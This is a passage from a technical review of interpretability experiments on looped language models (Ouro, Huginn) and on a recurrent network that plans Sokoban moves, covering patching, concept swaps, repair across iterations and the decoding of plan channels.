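| No map, with the steered run's values instead of patterns | 0 |
| No map, with patterns from iteration 2 placed in iteration 4 | 0 |
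| No map, with steered patterns in 16 other heads of the same layers | 0 |
| No map, with patterns from an unrelated graph | 0 |
| Map, with the unsteered run's patterns in the 16 heads | 0 |

This intervention gives an unusually clear result for a language model of this size, and the controls rule out several simple explanations. The iteration-2 control, which applies only to looped models, shows that the sixteen heads' patterns are specific to an iteration even though the heads use the same weights in every iteration.

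However, the patch covers only the end of the computation. The steered run had already completed three iterations and most of a fourth before those layers ran, so the sixteen patterns may point almost directly at the answer's name in the prompt. They show how the model retrieved the name, but not how it followed eight links to determine which one to retrieve. The experiment also used one fine-tuned copy of Ouro, so it doesn't show that the released model routes its computation the same way.

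### Later iterations can undo a change

Wang and Reid tested the released Ouro-2.6B on questions whose answers depend on an intermediate concept, such as a country. They took the state's component along that concept's Jacobian-lens direction and moved it onto the direction of another concept of the same kind. They did this in the middle layers at every token and counted how often the answer switched to match the new concept, with 48 trials per category.

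| Iterations changed | Countries | Months | Animals | Numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 0 | 73 of 192 (38%) |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 40 (21%) |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 48 (25%) |
| 2, 3 and 4, at double strength | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 14 (7%) |

In Ouro, a swap at iteration 3 alone worked 29% of the time. The same swap worked 42% of the time in Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer. Ouro answered only 66% of the questions correctly before any swap.

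The totals for iterations 2 and 4 are similar, but the failures have different causes. Wang and Reid recorded the rank of both answers at the end of every iteration. When a change at iteration 2 failed, the new answer had typically reached rank 7 by the end of that iteration. By the end of iteration 4, it had dropped to rank 44 and the original answer was back in first place, because the later iterations had restored it. No iteration follows iteration 4, so a change there cannot be undone this way. When those changes failed, the original answer was already first at the start of iteration 4, and the change came too late to raise the new answer above rank 11.

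Wang and Reid conclude that a change to Ouro has to continue through every remaining iteration, but the results by category suggest that this applies only to some categories. For countries, changing iteration 2 alone worked nearly as well as changing all three, so the later iterations mostly did not restore the original. They often did restore it for months and animals. A swapped month may be easier to undo because the lens directions for different months are much more alike than those for different countries (average cosine similarity 0.67 against 0.36). That explanation doesn't fit animals, whose average similarity is only 0.39.

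Removing a concept gives a similar picture. To remove a direction d of length 1, the researchers computed

h ← h − (h · d)d

which leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. They began with 42 questions that Ouro answered correctly and counted how many answers survived.

| What the researchers removed | Iteration 2 only | Last iteration only | Iterations 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction of the concept in the question | 42 | 32 | 30 |
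| The ten word directions that best describe each state | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten random word directions | not tested | not tested | 37 |

The second row shows that Ouro may need the concept at iteration 2, although the first row alone suggests otherwise. Wang and Reid infer that later iterations can restore one missing direction but not ten.

They describe the model as rebuilding the concept from the raw context. But Ouro is a carry loop, so it can rebuild the concept only from what the state still holds. Ten directions chosen to describe the state as well as possible probably include much of that information. Removing all ten may therefore destroy what the model uses to rebuild the concept, or other information that the answer needs, so the removal doesn't show that all ten directions carry the concept.

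### In Huginn only late changes last

Wang and Reid ran the same tests on Huginn, treating the final one or two iterations that each lens can read as a window. Swapping concepts in the last three windows changed 25 of 192 answers. Swapping in the last window alone also changed 25, with identical counts in every category, while swapping in the second-to-last window alone changed five. Removing ten directions in the last window changed all 28 answers tested, but removing them in the second-to-last window changed only one.

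Despite the low total, swapping concepts can change Huginn's output. When the researchers replaced a concept that the model was about to write, the new word entered its top five in 124 of 126 cases. Huginn answered only 44% of the intermediate-concept questions correctly before any swap, so it may often have had no intermediate concept to replace.

Early changes could fail because they fade or because the lens directions at that stage are the wrong ones to change. Wang and Reid's experiments on the repeated input favour the first explanation. They swapped the encoded prompt partway through the loop without changing the state, and the answer flipped in all 30 configurations. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one came close to first place within about four.

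They also weakened the encoded prompt instead of replacing it. At three quarters strength, at least seven of the eight prompts kept their original next token. At a quarter or less, none did, even when only the last four iterations were affected. Removing the prompt entirely after iteration 7 worsened the answer's median rank from 11 to 2,749 in one iteration and to about 40,000 soon after. This is weaker evidence than the swap, because Huginn never ran without its prompt in training and the collapse may partly result from the unfamiliar input. In the swap, both prompts are ordinary, and the loop still loses the first one's answer.

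### A change that lasts in a carry loop

Changes at a single iteration can also persist. *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) studies a small carry loop that runs four layers six times. The loop answers questions such as "start at this entity and follow these ten relations". The prompt gives only the starting entity and the relations, so the loop has to recall each fact from its weights.

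The researchers used probes to find the last entity the network had worked out so far, which they call the frontier. They chose donor runs that had got equally far along their own chains, so the match was by progress as well as by iteration. Then they replaced only the part of the state that identifies the entity, at one token and one iteration:

h ← h + P(h′ − h)

where P keeps the directions that the probe uses and discards the rest.

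When the state was changed along the entity directions at iterations 2 to 5, the model gave the answer implied by the donor's entity in at least 79% of cases. This was 67 to 82 percentage points more often than after equally large changes in random directions. At iteration 1, random changes already produced the donor's answer 51% of the time, so the result there is weak evidence about the entity directions in particular.

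Two further checks show that the network kept computing from the new entity instead of copying a finished answer. One iteration after a change at iterations 2 to 4, the next two entities matched the donor's chain in 81% to 98% of cases, while the fourth was essentially unaffected. The donor's final answer almost never appeared before iteration 5. In a second control, the donor had reached the same entity by a different route and had the same relations left to follow. The network still gave the original answer in more than 99.5% of cases, so the patch transferred the entity but not the route to it.

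The carry network of Liang and colleagues behaved similarly. Changing the entity at the fifth position of a 14-step chain, using a donor that started elsewhere but followed the same relations, redirected the final answer in 73% of 64 cases. So carrying the prompt only in the state does not by itself lead to repair. Ouro differs from these networks in its deep supervision, size and training on ordinary text, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

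### What a failed intervention can mean

Changing the state at one iteration alters the final answer only if the change affects something the network uses, the change lasts until the network uses it, and no later step restores the original. If the answer stays the same, any one of these conditions may have failed.

| Explanation | What the record shows after the change | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
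| Wrong coordinates | The answers' ranks hardly move, even straight away | Replace the whole state at the same place |
| Decay | The difference from the unchanged run shrinks at every iteration | Make the same change nearer the output |
| Repair | The ranks move, then the original answer returns | Repeat the change in every remaining iteration |

Decay can be fast. If each iteration keeps 30% of a change, less than 1% remains after four iterations. Decay and repair can also occur together, as they seem to in Huginn, where the repeated prompt restores the original answer while the change fades.

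If a researcher replaces the whole state at every token with one from a run that has a different answer, and this has no effect at any iteration, the experiment is probably faulty. When a narrower change has no effect, that is evidence that the component has no role only if the researcher has tried the change at several iterations and in all remaining ones. Even then, the strength of the change matters, since doubling the strength of the concept swap in Ouro made it work far less often. Researchers should therefore report ranks along with answers. When Wang and Reid added unrelated concepts to Huginn's state and asked the model what it was thinking of, none of the 97 concepts came near the top, but their median rank improved from 40,666 to 16,258. The change had reached the output but was too weak to alter the answer. If the model has a halting gate, the researcher also has to record whether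 the change made the model exit at a different iteration.

### Tests for a finished claim

Anyone who claims to have located a circuit in a loop should identify the components, iterations and tokens involved, and explain what each part contributes. The tests below extend those that *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applied to an ordinary transformer.

1. Sufficiency. Replace everything outside the proposed circuit with values from a corrupted run and check that the behaviour survives. The test should keep only the connections in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all outgoing connections of the chosen components inflated a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.
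2. Necessity. Corrupt the circuit and leave the rest alone. In a loop, this means testing each iteration separately and then all of them together, in case the same head supplies its own backup.
3. Matched controls. The patch should beat equally large changes elsewhere. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) required its patches to beat both an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit and donors that followed the same rule with different tokens. A looped model also needs the right heads patched from the wrong iteration.
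4. New inputs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, ranked the connections that a two-billion-parameter model used to add numbers of different lengths. The 64 combinations of lengths fell into roughly five families, and accuracy could differ by more than 20% between a long number plus a short one and the reverse. A circuit found on one kind of sum may not be the one that the model uses on another.
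5. Other seeds. The role should recur in other training runs, though the components may differ. In the three small networks of Wu and colleagues, the head that fetched the next node was a different one each time. Repeating the search on one model can also give different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 from five ordinary models doing a copying task, and found that circuits with different connections performed the same computation.
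6. Other depths. Run the model for more and fewer iterations and check whether the circuit stays at the same iteration, moves with the progress of the computation, or disappears. Training with a different number of iterations can change how many steps a network takes in each, so a circuit tied to "iteration 3" may describe a schedule rather than a mechanism.

None of the experiments on Ouro passes all six. The experiment on the sixteen heads comes closest. After the researchers disrupted the queries in three layers, restoring those heads' outputs repaired all 249 broken answers, while restoring sixteen neighbouring heads repaired none. But the experiment left the rest of the network intact and covered only one trained copy at one depth. Wang and Reid's results on repair recurred in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, where a swap worked 35% of the time when made at all remaining iterations and 17% when made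 only at iteration 2. That model was trained further from the same Ouro model, so it tests whether the results survive further training, not whether they hold for another seed.

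## A planning circuit found in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban

Researchers have gone further with a much smaller looped network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. In three studies, they measured how its play depends on depth, decoded its plans with probes, and found the weights that build those plans.

### The game and the network

A Sokoban player walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable, and playing well means thinking many moves ahead.

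The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a design Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a version with 1.29 million parameters, about 1/2000 as many as Ouro-2.6B. It runs three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine virtual layers. The layers receive the encoded board at every iteration, which makes this a re-read loop. The state at the end of one move becomes the starting state for the next.

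The state has the same layout as the board. Each layer's hidden state, h, holds 32 numbers for every square. The values of one of these numbers across the whole board form a channel, so the three layers have 96 channels. Each layer also has a second memory, c, and updates both at every iteration:

c(new) = f × c(old) + i × j

h(new) = o × tanh(c(new))

Here f, i, j and o are grids of numbers that the layer computes by convolution from the board, the neighbouring layer's state and its own previous h. A convolution computes each square's value as a weighted sum over that square and the ones around it, using the same set of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board.

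The network learned from rewards alone, without any rules or search procedure programmed into it. It received −0.1 for each move, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and +10 for finishing the level. After two billion moves of training, it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set called "medium". Its output head gives only scores for the next move (up, down, left or right) and an estimate of future reward, so any longer plan has to be in the hidden state.

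### Extra iterations and pacing

Researchers give the network more iterations by showing it the same board again and ignoring the move it chooses. Each of these "thinking steps" adds three iterations. Taufeeque and colleagues report that six thinking steps before the first move raised the success rate by 4.7%, and that the rate fell slightly with more than 16. The effect varied more on individual levels. The network solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more, and solved another only with 128.

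Much of the gain came from avoiding early mistakes. In levels that the network solved only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too soon without them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built levels around this mistake and tested a separately trained DRC on them. In each level, the obvious first push puts a box on a target at the entrance to a corridor, which cuts the agent off from another box at the far end. For corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the network needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps to solve at least half the levels. Difficulty here is the distance a plan has to cover, and the depth required grew with difficulty, which did not happen in the language models' MATH results.

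The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each move lowers its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels and concluded that most of them give the network time to compute. The network has no trained halting gate and always runs three iterations per move, so in normal play it can get more iterations only by making more moves.

Several experiments support this explanation. Most cycles began in the first five moves, when the plan was least complete. Giving the agent six thinking steps before its first move eliminated about 75% of these early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the network with an added action, standing still, that carried a smaller penalty than moving.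 The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agent stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time it spent on the two hardly changed.

Some cycles are probably accidental, since a quarter of the early ones remained after the thinking steps. The researchers found no clear internal signal for pacing. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle scored only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. The network has no separate gate to isolate, so deciding to spend more time is part of choosing the next move.

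Extra time helps only because the network carries its state from one move to the next. A ResNet, which carries no state between moves, also represented future box moves, but its plans did not improve over successive moves. According to *Looped Actor* (2026), carrying the state over also reduces the depth a Sokoban network needs within each move. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), which compared networks with the same computing budget, those with two and four layers per move solved 92% and 93% of test levels, while those with one and eight layers each solved 86%.

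### Decoding the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network stores its plan as a map. For each square, they trained one linear probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both probes could also predict "never". The researchers obtained the correct labels by letting the agent finish the level and recording what it did.

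The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could be highly accurate without finding any plan. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The table gives the average F1 score over the five possible answers, using the second layer's state as an example.

| What the probe reads | Agent's direction | Box's direction |
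|---|---|---|
| The board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| The state, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| The board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| The state, 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The probes that read the board are controls. Reading the surrounding squares as well helped them a lot, but it hardly helped the probes that read the network's state. The state at each square therefore already holds most of what the network has computed about that square.

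The researchers also tested whether the network stores its plan as a sequence of future moves. Probes for the action up to ten moves ahead did only slightly better than their controls, even though they read a layer's entire state and had 64 times as many parameters. If they had tested only this idea, they might have concluded that the network had no plan.

The plan improved as the network ran. Over 15 extra iterations before the first move, the probes' predictions of the agent's later behavior became steadily more accurate. In the network of Taufeeque and colleagues, a similar probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 moves in advance. This probe also provided more evidence about pacing. On hard levels, its F1 score was 51% when a cycle began, compared with 68% at the same point in levels without a cycle. The score then rose by 0.96 points per move during cycles and 0.60 outside them.

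### Editing the plan

To test whether the agent follows this map, Bush and colleagues changed it. Each answer that a probe can give has its own direction in the state, w. Adding that direction at one square,

state ← state + w

makes the state there look more like "never" or "push right". They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then wrote "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, over 200 levels of each type.

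| Layer edited | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls used random directions of similar size. They often worked too, and their success varied greatly between sets of directions, so the result for boxes in the first layer is fairly weak evidence.

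In a further test, the agent solved none of 200 corridor levels without extra iterations, called thinking steps, but solved most of them when given enough. Writing part of the right plan into the state at the corridor entrance let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed, with no added thinking steps. The thinking steps therefore probably help by letting the network complete this part of the plan.

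Taufeeque and colleagues made similar edits on standard hard levels. Instead of adding a fixed amount, they raised the probe's score for the new direction just to a target, α:

h ← h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

where p is the probe's direction. Edits to the box plan changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49% of cases. If they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that didn't immediately ruin the level, the figure rose to 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own path worked only 7% and 21% of the time by the same two measures.

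The low success with the agent's path is compatible with the rates of over 90% for the agent's route in the table above, because Bush and colleagues edited several squares, repeated the edits at every move, and used levels with two clear routes. On hard levels, the agent's path mostly follows from where the boxes have to go, so the rest of the plan still points to the original path after an edit to a single square. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually made a better one and followed it. Wang and Reid observed the same kind of repair in Ouro.

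### From probes to channels

The probes don't show which channels hold the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network by eye and found that single channels held the plan, so they didn't need a probe to read it.

| Group | Channels | What a strong value on a square indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box here will move in the channel's direction |
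| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave here in the channel's direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | A mixture of directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's very next move |
| Objects | 8 | Usually a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups are the path channels. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover moves ten to fifty steps away. This separation lets the network plan two pushes from the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one, because the earlier push suppresses the short-term channel that would hold the later one.

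The researchers tested the labels by setting each channel's previous value to zero and letting the network recompute it from the current board and the other channels. This erases stored plans but otherwise leaves the channel working normally. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, and erasing their memory cut the share by 41.3%.

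They then edited the channels directly to make the agent take a different action. Editing the channels that spread the next action across the board worked 99.7% of the time, but this is close to editing the output itself. The box-movement channels are more informative about planning, and editing them worked 86.3% of the time, only slightly better than the earlier probe's 82.5%. Editing the channels for the agent's path worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe.

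A channel's meaning can also change between iterations. One channel in the third layer marks the agent's square at the first iteration of each move, but at the last iteration it signals across the whole board that the next move is to the left.

### How the kernels extend a route

Since the path channels are maps, researchers can read the kernels between them as rules for moving a plan around the board. The encoder starts a route by marking squares next to boxes and targets. "Plan extension kernels" then lengthen the route one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target.

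In an idealised row with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7, the agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6. The encoder marks squares 1 and 6 in the box-right channel. The first application of the kernels adds squares 2 and 5, and the second adds 3 and 4, which completes the route. Extending from the box alone would take five applications. In the real network, each layer can extend the route at each iteration, so a plan can grow by several squares per move.

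Negative contributions from the encoder and the object channels stop the same kernels from extending a route past its ends or through a wall. Other kernels turn a route by passing it from one direction's channel to another's. These are weaker than those that extend it straight, so a plan usually continues straight until something blocks it.

Extension also lets the network abandon a dead end. A blocked square gets a negative value, which the kernels spread back along the route as they do positive ones. In one 20 × 20 level, a route growing backward from the target reached a fork, continued straight and ended at a wall. The negative value spread back and weakened that branch, and the other branch then grew until it met the route from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the planned route went straight through the wall.

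They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the fact that short-term channels also use negative values for other purposes, such as choosing between routes.

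### How the network chooses a route

When two routes start from the same square, the short-term channels for their directions suppress each other. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the state at the first iteration, and the slightly stronger one eliminated the other within two moves. When the researchers set the kernels between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

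The shorter of two routes usually wins because the kernels finish connecting it first. The channels don't appear to measure a route's length, even though training penalises every move and so favours short routes. A longer route should therefore win if it has a large enough head start. The researchers tested this on one level by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7. When each route needed two more squares, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more and the shorter one still needed two, it chose the shorter. This supports the explanation well, because only the head start differed.

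Values in the path channels faded as a route grew, which led to a second prediction, that the kernels would be too weak for distances beyond those in training. To run the network on larger boards, the researchers replaced its fixed-size output stage with a small probe. The original network solved a zigzag level only up to 15 × 15 squares. Multiplying the hidden-state update kernels by 1.2 extended this to 25 × 25, but larger factors could trap the plan in a loop.

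The researchers disagree about whether this process is search. Bush and colleagues compare it to a search that runs forward and backward at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the most valuable. They didn't find competing plans held at the same time or a value for each plan, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search. The later study did find competing routes, which the network compares by strength. A route's strength depends on how soon and how firmly it connects, so the network does compare plans, but by a poor measure of their outcomes.

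Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a term from 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal optimisation. The experiments support the claim that the network constructs and selects plans towards the targets, but whether selecting plans by strength counts as optimising a goal depends on the definition of optimisation.

### Why this case was tractable

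The network is small enough for researchers to inspect every channel. Convolution keeps information about a square close to that square, so a channel looks like a picture of the board, and the same kernel applies at every square and iteration. Because the rules of Sokoban are fully known, the researchers could predict what a useful kernel should look like. A conventional solver can also supply the best solution to each level. A language model's state has no comparable layout, and nobody has a list of the intermediate steps it should compute.

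The channels were also unusually easy to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for clearer units than the channels by training sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a state as a combination of a few learned features. Every interpretable feature they found already had its own channel, and the channels identified the next action more accurately than the features did.

The researchers ran many of the tests for a located circuit, including tests of necessity, matched controls and other training runs. An automatic labelling method found path channels and similar extension kernels in four more networks trained with different random seeds, and most of those networks also had the mutual suppression pattern. But the researchers didn't repeat the interventions on those networks, and the automatic method only partly reproduced their manual labels on the original network (F1 of 73.7%). They also haven't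 shown that the described circuit can play the game by itself, because the 37 other channels kept computing within each move even when their memory was erased.

The analysis also simplifies the network by mostly ignoring its second memory, c, although replacing c with its average at the start of each move cut the success rate by 21%.

Some behaviour is still unexplained. The agent may push one box partway, switch to another and then return to the first. This can save moves, but the circuit doesn't explain when the agent switches. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan the network chooses for no apparent reason. Bush and colleagues also tested their network on boards with no agent. The network still planned routes from boxes to targets, but on some boards the whole plan later disappeared from its state.
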